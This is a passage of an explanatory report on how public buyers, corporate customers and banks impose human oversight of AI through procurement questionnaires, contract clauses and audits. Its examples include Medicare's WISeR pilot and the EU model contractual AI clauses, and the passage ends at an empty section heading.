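# How banks, corporate customers and public buyers require human oversight of AI

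## What does it mean for a bank or a buyer to act as a gatekeeper for AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people approve, monitor, stop, correct or review what an AI system does. Legislatures can require it, and so can government agencies, large corporations and banks when they act as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper can withhold something a company needs, such as a contract, a loan or payment services, until the company meets its conditions. Companies rarely publish their contracts and loan agreements, so most of what outsiders know about these conditions comes from governments and regulators.

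Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is a real example of a buyer acting as a gatekeeper. On January 1, 2026, it began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Doctors in those states must get permission before Medicare will cover more than a dozen treatments. Their requests go to private technology firms, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, encouraged to use AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that a human clinician must review every denial and that a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. The Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *CMS Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* told prospective applicants that they must also have clinicians with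 the right expertise to validate coverage decisions.

So a company that wants this work has to employ people who can overrule its software. But a company earns more when refusals stand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the companies' pay depends on requests that never became a paid claim. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials it questioned.

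### Who the gatekeepers are

CMS is in the position of a public buyer here, a government body that buys goods or services under procurement rules, although it chose the companies through a call for applications to a pilot. A public buyer can refuse a contract, hold back payment or decline to renew. A supplier is the company that sells the buyer an AI system, or a service that it performs with AI. A large corporate customer has much the same options with its suppliers. A bank has more, because besides buying software and outsourced services, it lends money and provides the accounts and payment services that a business needs to collect its money.

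Banks were policing other companies long before AI. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, traces how US regulators came to require the largest companies to supervise their business partners. Citibank audits call centres for deceptive sales practices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors. Firms with such duties must reserve a contractual right to inspect the outside company, and must pressure or punish it when they find a violation. A bank that audits a call centre for deceptive sales practices has the same reason to do so when software talks to the customers.

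### Four forms of human oversight

The phrase "human oversight" covers four arrangements, which differ a good deal in cost and in the errors they catch.

Approval before an action means that a person decides whether an AI system's proposed action goes ahead. Stratman reported, from testimony to the city council, that an AI tool in New York City looks for mismatches in the calculation of food benefits before an employee processes the case. Approval can also be limited to some cases. In a case study on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) advises that people should review possible denials in which the system has low confidence. This costs less, but the cases are chosen using the system's own estimate of its reliability, so nobody reviews a wrong denial in which the system has high confidence.

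Under monitoring with the power to stop, someone watches the overall results and can halt the system, but nobody checks each decision. Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic technology group Code for America, suggested in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that states try a system in a few small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. The people watching can recognize a sharp drop only if they know what to expect. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set Medicaid home care hours, thousands of residents lost hours, and the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

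Review after a decision usually takes the form of an appeal. In WISeR, the company loses its fee if an appeal succeeds, which gives it some reason to avoid wrong decisions. But the review covers only patients who appeal, and it comes after the harm. Axios notes that people whom a state wrongly refuses can go months without compensation, even if they later regain their benefits.

Records make review possible, but they are easy to overlook because they don't involve a person saying yes or no. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, found that for more than a year and a half after the algorithm came into use, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. De Liban eventually worked it out on his own. An appeals officer without such an explanation can hear a complaint but cannot tell whether the software erred. Useful records would show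 what information the system had, what it recommended, and whether a person changed the result.

A single rule can be hard to classify. The WISeR rule amounts to an approval step if a clinician sees the file before the refusal goes out, but not if the patient has already received it.

### The product for sale and the company's own use

A gatekeeper can apply any of these arrangements to the AI product a company sells or to the company's own use of AI. People who talk about "requiring human oversight" often conflate the two.

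New York's food-benefit tool counts as a product. The city developed it with the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, and city employees use it. That makes the city the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or in a service it provides. Conditions on such a purchase concern the tool's design: whether employees can see why it flagged a case, whether they can override it, and whether it keeps a log. The supplier can promise these features, but it cannot promise that anyone at the city will use them.

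In WISeR, the agency buys finished reviews and the supplier deploys the AI, so the conditions concern the supplier's conduct: whom it employs, what those people examine and how long they have. By its own account in TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, uses simple bots for intake and AI agents to summarise clinical records and compare them with guidelines, while people check the process so that it does not deny requests inappropriately. Genzeon was also among the companies that received letters from CMS. A lender's conditions concern conduct too, since the lender buys no AI from the borrower and cares only how the borrower runs its business.

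Confusing the two lets each party assume that the other is supplying the people to oversee the AI. Florida's 2026–27 budget told the state's Department of Children and Families to hire an AI vendor that would analyse decisions on food benefits and identify and correct the wrong ones. Florida's Democratic members of Congress then asked how the vendor would ensure human oversight, according to News From The States' *Florida Democrats press DeSantis administration for details about AI contract for SNAP* (2026). The department decides who is eligible, so oversight is its job if its staff act on the vendor's findings, but the vendor's job if the vendor makes the corrections itself. The budget's wording allows either reading. Such vagueness seems to be common. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) observes that where public bodies specify the interaction between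 people and AI at all, they leave the supplier to decide how the system should behave.

### Why a gatekeeper would care

Gatekeepers' best documented motive is their own legal duty. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (Karathanasis, 2025) explains how this applies to public authorities under the EU AI Act. The Act attaches its strictest duties for permitted uses to systems it classes as high-risk. An authority that uses such systems must follow the provider's instructions and, for certain systems, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. Both tasks require information that only the supplier has, so the authority places demands on the supplier through the technical specification, the scoring of bids and the terms of the contract. In the American Express order, the regulator similarly put the duty on the bank, which had to put conditions on its debt collectors.

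Liability is a related worry. De Liban sued Arkansas, which had deployed the system, so a public buyer that knows of the case has a reason to ask its supplier for records. Reputation matters most to firms that sell to the public. *The New Gatekeepers* suggests that these firms may respond better to public concern than accountants or auditors do, because accountants and auditors deal mainly with the companies they check.

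Financial penalties don't reliably make a state more careful about whom it refuses. Florida's error rate in food benefits was 12.97 percent in fiscal 2025. Under a 2025 federal law, a state with an error rate of 10 percent or more must pay 15 percent of the food costs, which is close to $1 billion for Florida. This gives the state a strong reason to reduce errors. But most of its errors were overpayments, and a state can avoid much of the bill by catching those without taking any more care to avoid wrongly refusing families.

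A lender has a reason to ask who supervises a borrower's AI, because the borrower may fail to repay if the system leads to lawsuits or loses it a major contract. This is an inference from how lending works, and it doesn't apply where bad oversight hurts outsiders without hurting the borrower's finances.

Gatekeepers may also have a reason to monitor too little. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the legal literature, reports an argument by the scholar Jennifer Arlen about employers who are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring helps these employers prevent wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that makes them easier to convict, so some will monitor too little. Arlen was writing about employers, but a bank that collects detailed logs from an AI supplier also gathers evidence that could be used against it. Ignorance is a weaker defence where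 the law penalises a gatekeeper for failing to take reasonable steps.

### When gatekeeping works

The legal theory of gatekeepers comes from the law professor Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it by refusing to cooperate, such as the accountant who signs off a fraudulent client's books. Kraakman gave four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies:

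- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- Private parties have too little incentive to act as gatekeepers unprompted.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the burden that gatekeeping places on innocent people who deal with the same gatekeeper. His conditions are for forcing someone into the role. A bank or buyer that sets terms for its own reasons does not need to meet the first two, but it will achieve little unless it can block the conduct and detect it.

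A gatekeeper's power to block a company depends on whether that company can do business elsewhere. In a later survey, Kraakman describes withholding goods or services as the gatekeeper's chief tool, and notes that its success against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily they can bypass an honest gatekeeper. Traditional Medicare is a very large customer, but a supplier that loses its WISeR work may well have other business, because CMS looked for companies with expertise in handling approvals for other payers, including private Medicare plans. A software company that one bank turns away can try another, unless supervisors push every bank to ask for the same thing.

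A gatekeeper's power also depends on whether it pays the firm it oversees or is paid by it. *The New Gatekeepers* contrasts an outside auditor with a large firm that polices its own suppliers. When the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an auditor to certify its privacy practices, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could respond by hiring another. A large firm is its suppliers' customer, and losing its business can be devastating for them. A bank has this power when it buys AI, but when it lends it is the seller, and a borrower who dislikes its terms can look for another lender. Evidence that banks control their suppliers is therefore only weak evidence that they control their borrowers.

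Failures of human oversight are harder to detect than many other problems a gatekeeper might police. Zittrain recounts Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities; bouncers, who turn away parties that fail a simple test; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client through a long relationship. A bouncer can check that a contract provides for a reviewer, but it takes a chaperone, with access to records and time to examine them, to find out whether the reviewer reads the file or just clicks through it.

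Some scholars doubt that the law should compel gatekeeping. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very difficult to show. Nobody has shown it for AI oversight. Kraakman's accountants were also guarding against fraud, which is illegal whether or not an accountant objects. Running an AI system without a human reviewer is often legal, so a customer that forbids it is writing the rule as well as enforcing it.

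### Regulation by contract

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) uses the term "regulation by contract" for setting the rules on AI use through agreements between the government and individual suppliers rather than by statute. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, considers this approach inadequate for the US military. The Federation of American Scientists, however, recommends standard AI clauses to US states because contract language can bring concrete benefits without new legislation. A later article in Lawfare describes how federal purchasing can make a voluntary framework effectively compulsory for companies that want government business.

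Unlike a law, which binds everyone within its scope, a contract binds only the parties who signed it. The WISeR terms apply to six companies and would not cover a private insurer that ran identical software. The patient is not a party to those terms either. When an AI model reaches the buyer inside another company's product, the model's developer may have no contract with the buyer, and the developer's rights and duties may be set out in a separate commercial agreement.

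Enforcement also moves from a regulator or prosecutor to the customer. CMS sent its suppliers formal requests for information and demands for corrective action, but another customer with the same terms might have let the matter drop. Contract remedies also tend to come late. Tillipman argues that by the time a supplier terminates a contract over how a government uses its system, the conduct has already happened. The same problem arises when a customer objects to a supplier's conduct, since ending a WISeR contract would not undo the months a patient had spent waiting for an operation.

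Contractual requirements may differ from legislation most in their visibility. A legislature debates a statute in public and then publishes it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* warns that contractual limits on AI can take effect quietly and may relieve the political pressure for legislation. Even with a public buyer, outsiders may have to go to court to learn how the terms are working. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used public-records law to sue CMS in March 2026 for records on WISeR. It obtained about 1,000 pages, which Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, summarised as evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. The warning letters to the companies came out only on October 27, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) described a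 further batch of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Public-records law does not cover the files of a private bank, where its contracts with software suppliers and loan agreements with borrowers normally stay.

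## How does a demand for human oversight become something a supplier must do?

Governments publish many of the forms they use to buy AI, so a demand for oversight is easiest to follow, from the first request to the last remedy, in a public purchase. Suppose a state agency wants a cloud-based AI system to assess applications for benefits, with staff from the supplier checking the refusals the system proposes. The agency asks for "meaningful human oversight", but nobody can enforce that phrase as it stands, because it could describe a specialist who reads each file or a clerk who approves a hundred refusals an hour.

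Much of the detail below comes from the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote for government departments that buy AI. The agency offers it only as guidance, so the terms suppliers have signed may be weaker.

### Screening and the questionnaire

The buyer first has to find out whether a supplier uses AI at all. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, warns Australian agencies that if a contract doesn't prevent the use of AI, suppliers may already be using it without the agency's knowledge. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template from a network of mostly US public agencies, recommends using the call for bids to tell suppliers to report any AI they plan to use, even when the agency didn't ask for AI. Australia's model clauses go further for services such as consulting. The Australian Government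 Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) explains that under these clauses a supplier needs the buyer's approval before it uses AI in the work.

The buyer then decides how risky the purchase is. Under the GovAI Coalition's handbook, this depends mainly on how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. An applicant for benefits usually can't, so the example counts as high-risk. The agency also sets minimum requirements at this point, and a supplier that doesn't meet them cannot compete for the contract.

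The next step is a questionnaire, such as the Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, which state agencies must complete whenever they buy an AI system from an outside company. The supplier must provide documents on how the model works, its known limits, its test results and its version history. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the state may not use it to make decisions. If the supplier would train its own models on state data without clear limits, the agency must not proceed. Otherwise the agency approves the supplier, approves it with conditions or rejects it.

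Virginia's form lists 17 AI provisions for the contract, including audits, rollback to an earlier model and notice of failures. None mentions a human reviewer or a power to override the system, though two require compliance with the state's general AI standards. The state deals with oversight in a separate impact assessment, which the agency completes before the purchase. Someone then has to write the agency's commitments into the supplier's contract, and that step would be easy to forget.

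The GovAI Coalition requires the supplier to say whether a person can overwrite the system's outputs. The agency must also place the system at one of four levels of human oversight: the system operates with no human intervention, people occasionally review its results, people can override any individual action, or the system only makes recommendations and cannot act without a person.

The agency must also record whether the supplier, the department or both will intervene, and who has the authority to stop the system. These are good questions because a false answer is easy to recognise later. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that AI-specific questions are rarely part of ordinary state and local purchasing in the US, and that governments typically lack the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks. As a result, a supplier's confident answer may go unchallenged.

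### Writing a requirement that someone can test

Buyers define most of what human oversight requires in the technical specification, which sets out what the supplier must deliver. According to AGS, the Australian clauses state the supplier's duties on human oversight in broad terms. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore tells buyers to be as prescriptive as possible in the specification. It suggests, for instance, that the system remind users to examine its outputs critically, or offer several outputs to choose from. Similarly, O'Connell writes in *Beyond the Buzzwords* that procurement officers still have to turn the EU's model clauses into measurable specifications, award criteria and contract terms.

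*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* offers a method for doing this. Its four researchers, who work in Finland, reviewed literature on human-AI interaction, AI ethics, requirements engineering and public procurement. They grouped the recurring themes into five dimensions, choosing ones that a buyer could specify and evaluate:

- Transparency and explainability: what the system must explain, to whom, and at what stage.
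- Human oversight and control: which decisions need a person's confirmation, how people can override or suspend the system, and who holds each of these powers.
- User competence and cognitive load: what training users need, how clear the warnings are, and how much users must take in when time is short.
- Accountability and traceability: what the system logs, which model version produced a result, and which person or component did what.
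- Adaptivity and behavioural predictability: how far the system may change by itself, and who approves updates.

The researchers then turn each principle into a requirement and each requirement into one of three kinds of clause. A mandatory requirement sets the minimum that every bidder must meet. An evaluation criterion awards points to bidders who exceed that minimum. An acceptance condition specifies how the buyer will check the feature before using the system. Their example is a case-handling system that lets an operator override any AI recommendation and logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

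Nobody has tested the scheme on a real purchase, so there is no evidence yet that buyers who use it get better oversight. The researchers call their contribution conceptual and leave validation to future work. Their own example shows how hard the drafting is, because a supplier could meet it in full with an override button that no operator ever presses. The researchers themselves warn that a control can exist technically but be unusable because of a poor interface or time pressure.

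For the benefits system, the agency could replace "meaningful human oversight" with three requirements:

1. A trained reviewer with the power to reverse the system's recommendation opens the applicant's file and records a reason before any refusal goes out. The log shows the recommendation, the reviewer, the time and the final decision for every refusal.
2. The agency mixes 200 applications with wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones. The reviewers correct at least 90 percent of them.
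3. A named agency official can halt automated assessment within ten minutes, and the supplier's staff then handle urgent applications by hand within two working days.

The numbers are invented, and a real agency would set them according to how much harm a wrong refusal does. The planted errors matter most, because a reviewer who accepts whatever the software proposes can still produce a perfect log but will catch none of them. The agency also has to plant enough cases, since a team that catches 80 percent of errors on average would pass about one time in five with only 20 cases, but almost never with 200. The test's weakness is that somebody has to prepare convincing wrong cases, which will cover only the kinds of error the agency thought of.

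### Scoring, signing and testing

The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on government purchasing, advises buyers to fix and weight their scoring criteria before they read any bids. It also recommends a paid pilot. The GovAI Coalition's sample scoring model has ten categories, each worth up to five points. In the category that covers human correction, a bidder earns five points for "robust monitoring, efficient correction mechanisms, and clear user involvement".

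If an agency gave every category equal weight, a bidder with the lowest mark for monitoring and correction would lose only four points out of 50, and could make them up with better training materials and clearer documentation. The agency can avoid this by making the three requirements mandatory and giving points only to bidders that exceed them, for example by catching 97 percent of the planted errors. It can also score a demonstration or a prototype, as the Finnish researchers suggest, since it can learn little from a well-written bid about how the reviewers work.

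The winning bidder then signs a contract that makes its promises binding. Under the Australian template, the supplier must ensure that people can effectively oversee the system. Its own oversight staff must understand the system's limits and be able to spot anomalies. The supplier must also give the buyer's staff enough information to disregard, override or reverse an output. If it also configures the system or builds it to order, it must warn those staff about relying on the system too much. The system must keep automatic logs and have a "circuit breaker" that lets the buyer stop it immediately. "Effectively" is hardly more precise than "meaningful", so the agency still needs to attach its three requirements to the contract.

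The oversight terms an agency can get depend on what it is buying. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* explains that a buyer of a customised system can write its own requirements into the contract, while a buyer of an off-the-shelf product can check how far the supplier's standard terms meet its requirements. It also cautions that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

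Human oversight can also enter a contract as a concession. An article in the National Law Review suggests that when a supplier refuses to cover the customer's losses from biased or inaccurate outputs, the customer can ask for human review instead. The drawback is that the supplier must supervise its system but has less to lose if the supervision fails than if it had agreed to cover those losses.

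Before the agency starts paying for the system in full, it can test whether the supplier delivers what it promised. Acceptance testing is optional in the Australian template. A buyer that includes it can require a plan listing the conditions, data and expected result of each test. The buyer can also run the system in live use, for 45 days by default under the government's related marketplace terms. The benefits agency could plant its wrong recommendations during this period.

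A supplier that fails the test must fix the problem and repeat the test. If it still hasn't passed after 15 business days, or a longer period set by the buyer, the buyer can treat the failure as a breach of contract. While the supplier is late with a milestone, the buyer can withhold the payment tied to it, and some contracts add fixed damages for the delay. But if the buyer doesn't report a result by its own deadline, which is 20 business days by default, the system counts as accepted. An overstretched agency could lose its strongest position this way without anyone having checked the reviewers.

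### Keeping the requirement alive

Passing the test shows only that the supplier had good reviewers during the test. It might later hand the reviews to a cheaper subcontractor, which never signed the agency's contract. Buyers deal with this through a flow-down clause, a term that the supplier must also impose on its subcontractors. The Australian template's privacy clause, for example, requires the supplier to ensure that its subcontractors obey privacy law. The template also keeps the supplier fully responsible for the work, whoever performs it. The supplier must identify the other companies in its supply chain on request, and the buyer can order it to stop using one of them after a risk review. For the benefits system, the flow-down clause should also cover the reviewers' logs and the planted errors. Otherwise, the agency could hold the supplier liable for poor reviews but would have trouble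 detecting them.

A new model can undermine oversight even if the reviewers stay the same, because people who have learned one model's typical mistakes may miss another's. Under the template, the supplier may use only an AI model that the buyer has approved. The supplier must seek approval again before making a change that would take the model outside the agreed requirements, and the buyer can end the contract if it doesn't approve the change. These requirements include the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of its data. An update from the same developer could therefore make quite different mistakes and still need no approval, unless the specification also covers performance.

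Other buyers' forms fill some of this gap. The GovAI Coalition wants a new AI FactSheet, a summary of the system's data, performance and limits, after any material change. Virginia requires a chance to test updates to high-risk systems before they go live. An optional Australian clause requires the supplier to keep earlier versions and return to one on request. The benefits agency could combine these measures by repeating its planted-error test before each new model version goes live. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, also recommends decommissioning triggers, conditions under which the buyer will retire a system. One trigger might be two failed error tests in a row.

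To find out what happens between tests, the buyer needs an audit right, which is a contractual right to inspect or test the supplier's system and records. The Australian template gives the buyer access to the supplier's records and to the premises where the supplier does the work. Buyers can also demand a quarterly report demonstrating human oversight, with evidence that it is accurate. They have some reason to doubt a supplier's report on its own reviewers. Virginia's list of contract provisions includes a right to independent testing, which gives the supplier less control over the result.

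If something goes badly wrong, the circuit breaker lets the buyer suspend the system at once. The supplier of a ready-made system must also stop the system when the supplier learns of an incident. For custom systems, this duty is optional. A supplier that thinks stopping would do more irreversible harm than continuing must contact the buyer immediately to find a solution. In the benefits example, a sudden halt might leave families without money.

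The final remedy is termination, which costs the supplier its remaining income from the contract. The supplier must also help move the work to the agency or a new supplier, for three months by default. Termination is a weak threat if the agency cannot manage without the system. The GovAI Coalition's impact assessment form includes a question about how the agency would continue the service without the AI, and an agency with no answer will probably tolerate a lot before it ends the contract.

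### When does it pay a supplier to comply?

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the benefits contract brings the supplier a margin of 2 million before it spends anything on oversight. Building the review screens, logs and stop control and training the reviewers costs 600,000 once. The system will propose 200,000 refusals over the life of the contract, and reviewing them at 4 each costs 800,000. The supplier complies because it still keeps 600,000 after spending 1.4 million on oversight.

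A small rival has only 500,000 at stake, which is less than the set-up cost alone, so it stays out. At the large supplier's rates, each case brings in 10 and costs 4 to review, leaving 6 towards the set-up cost, so a supplier needs 100,000 cases to break even. The requirement shuts out small suppliers even if they review just as carefully, and an agency with fewer bidders will find it harder to impose its terms next time.

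These results depend on who pays and how many customers share the cost. The large supplier would also refuse if each review cost more than 7. The rival could comply if it used the same review tools for several customers, rented them cheaply from another company, or had the agency pay for the set-up. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that suppliers may pass the cost of its AI risk-management clauses on to buyers by raising prices, and it offers a simpler clause for lower-risk projects.

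A supplier that complies at the start may not continue to. Once it has spent the 600,000 and passed the acceptance test, it could save 800,000 by skipping the reviews. If it would lose the whole 2 million when caught, the probability of being caught must be above 40 percent to deter it, because at 40 percent the expected loss only equals the saving (0.4 × 2 million = 800,000).

That threshold is optimistic because it assumes that the supplier loses its margin on the whole contract, whereas ordinary termination takes away only the margin it has not yet earned. If the agency discovers the cheating halfway through the contract, the supplier loses 1 million, and the required probability doubles to 80 percent. After 60 percent of the contract, the remaining margin is 800,000, and from then on even certain discovery wouldn't deter the supplier. A clause that makes the supplier repay past fees would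 restore the deterrent. So would the prospect of losing other customers. If those were worth another 2 million, a 20 percent chance of discovery would be enough.

The agency also has to act on what it finds. If it discovers the cheating 80 percent of the time but ends the contract in only half of those cases, the supplier faces a 40 percent chance of losing the work, which is just short of what would deter it. Instead of skipping the reviews openly, a cautious supplier could tell its reviewers to spend a quarter of the time on each file, which would save 600,000 and leave the logs looking complete. A chance above 30 percent of losing 2 million would deter this, but the agency would struggle to reach even that by reading logs, so it would need the planted errors.

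One agency's demand can also protect people affected by the decisions of the supplier's other customers. Suppose those customers don't ask for oversight and have 100,000 proposed refusals between them. A separate version of the system without reviews would cost 500,000 to build and maintain, while reviewing their cases would cost 400,000. The supplier saves 100,000 by giving every customer the same oversight.

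The separate version would be cheaper, though, if there were more than 125,000 such cases or if it cost less than 400,000. That lower cost seems likely for human review, because the supplier may only need to change a setting and schedule fewer staff. Logs, override buttons and stop controls cost almost nothing per case once the supplier has built them, and removing them takes work, so suppliers should be much more likely to extend these tools to other customers than to provide the staff who are supposed to use them.

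## What do public buyers outside the United States require?

The European Commission hosts voluntary model clauses for buying AI, including oversight terms, which public bodies in the European Union can attach to their ordinary purchase contracts. Canada and South Korea instead place duties on the public bodies that buy or use AI, while the UK and Australia rely mostly on guidance.

### The EU model clauses

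The European standard clauses for buying AI are based on terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. Jeroen Naves (2023) adapted those terms in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, following the draft AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The September 2023 draft updated a text from that April. Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* mentions two roundtables with the Commission's industry department and a network of large public buyers.

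The current texts are dated February 2025. They came out on March 5 that year, after the Act had become law, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a version for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems and a commentary. These appear to be the latest versions, since a May 2026 entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a database of government initiatives, still describes the February 2025 light version.

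The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) opens with a disclaimer that it is a working document and not an official position. Once signed, however, the clauses bind the buyer and supplier like any other contract terms. They are not a complete contract. Naves's draft left payment, acceptance, delivery times and liability to the main agreement. A buyer therefore has to connect the clauses to that agreement, for instance by making the last payment depend on a successful test of the oversight features.

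Under the high-risk version, the buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification of the system. The supplier must let the auditors interview its staff and visit its premises. If the supplier doesn't fix a defect by the deadline in the audit report, it is automatically in default, and the buyer may publish the audit's conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor and normally compensates the supplier for its time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a failure.

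The Dutch text of the light version, the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025), has almost the same article on human oversight as the high-risk version, but it has no audit section. Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, which compares the two versions article by article, also finds that the light version doesn't require a conformity assessment, the supplier's formal check of its system before delivery. The supplier must still hand over the information needed to show that it complies, but a buyer that doubts this information has no right to an audit unless the main contract provides one.

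The light version is stricter in two respects. It requires the supplier to help the buyer assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and to help explain individual decisions to the people affected. Both duties are optional in the high-risk version, so a buyer who accepts the defaults for a high-risk system could get less of this help than a buyer of a lower-risk one.

### The oversight article, line by line

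Article 7 of the high-risk clauses copies most of Article 14 of the AI Act (the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 27, 2026). Both begin by requiring that the system be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act requires this of high-risk systems in general, but the contract makes it the supplier's promise to a particular buyer, who can enforce it without waiting for a regulator.

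The next paragraph gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both the intended use and misuse that the supplier could reasonably foresee. Under the Act, oversight matters "in particular" where risks persist despite the other safeguards. The model clause omits "in particular", so read literally it limits oversight to those remaining risks, and a supplier might argue for that reading to narrow its obligations. A court would probably read the clause in the light of the Act, but a buyer can avoid the argument by restoring the words.

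The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It then introduces "one or both of the following types of measures" but doesn't list them. The Dutch light version also omits the list. In the Act, the two types are measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. For a system that assesses benefit applications, a built-in measure might be a screen that displays the evidence behind a proposed refusal, and a measure for the deployer might be a limit on how many files one person reviews in a day.

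Without the list, the article no longer clearly requires the supplier to work out what the buyer's own staff must do. Other parts of the clauses partly make up for this by requiring the supplier to assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, and to describe them in the instructions for use. A buyer would still benefit from copying the missing lines from the Act.

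The fourth paragraph has the most substance. Before delivery, the supplier must build in or take measures that enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
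- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The Act's list is nearly identical. Neither text requires reviewers to catch any particular share of the system's errors. A supplier could satisfy the point on automation bias with an on-screen warning, even if reviewers soon stopped reading it.

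Training has also become less prominent. Naves's 2023 draft named training for the buyer's employees as an example of an oversight measure, but the 2025 version of Article 7 leaves it out. Training now appears in the article on risk management, and only "if applicable". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A buyer that wants competent reviewers therefore has to set its own definition of competence.

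The article ends with an optional paragraph requiring the supplier to carry out the measures described in Annex F, which the buyer and supplier have to write.

The clauses have no counterpart to Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd with facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's rule would still apply once it takes effect, but the buyer would have no contractual promise that the system supports two separate checks. Oregon State Bar's guide for companies' legal departments claims that using the high-risk clauses ensures alignment with all the regulatory requirements, which is wrong for biometric identification.

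Article 7 also covers the product, not anyone's conduct. It requires that a person be able to override the system, but doesn't oblige the supplier to employ that person. If an agency buys finished reviews, as Medicare does in the WISeR pilot, it needs separate terms on who examines the files and how long they have.

### Buying before the law applies

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing applications for public benefits. The new date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

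The commentary on the clauses, as Oregon State Bar quotes it, describes them as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". The postponement lengthens that period. For public buyers it can last well beyond 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

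Suppose an agency signs a four-year contract for a benefits system and receives the system on July 1, 2027. If the design doesn't change significantly, the supplier has until August 2030 to meet the Act's oversight requirements, so the agency cannot rely on Article 14 for just over three years. Under the model clauses, the supplier must provide the same oversight features from delivery until the contract ends. Even an agency that buys in 2029 could receive an exempt system if the supplier first sold that model before December 2027.

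A buyer that uses the clauses now gets rights that the law doesn't yet give it, but it has to enforce them itself, because no market regulator will fine the supplier for breaching Article 14 before the article applies. Data protection law and other existing rules still hold, but they don't replace a contractual right to a stop button or a log.

The delay probably also weakens the buyer in negotiations. In 2025 the buyer could tell a supplier that the law would soon require these features anyway. Now the supplier can answer that the deadline is years away and ask for more money. But a supplier that wants to keep selling to European authorities will have to build most of the features by 2030, so the buyer is mainly asking it to spend the money earlier. By default, the clauses give the supplier no extra payment for the work they require, so a sensible bidder will include the cost in its price.

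### Who fills in the blank pages?

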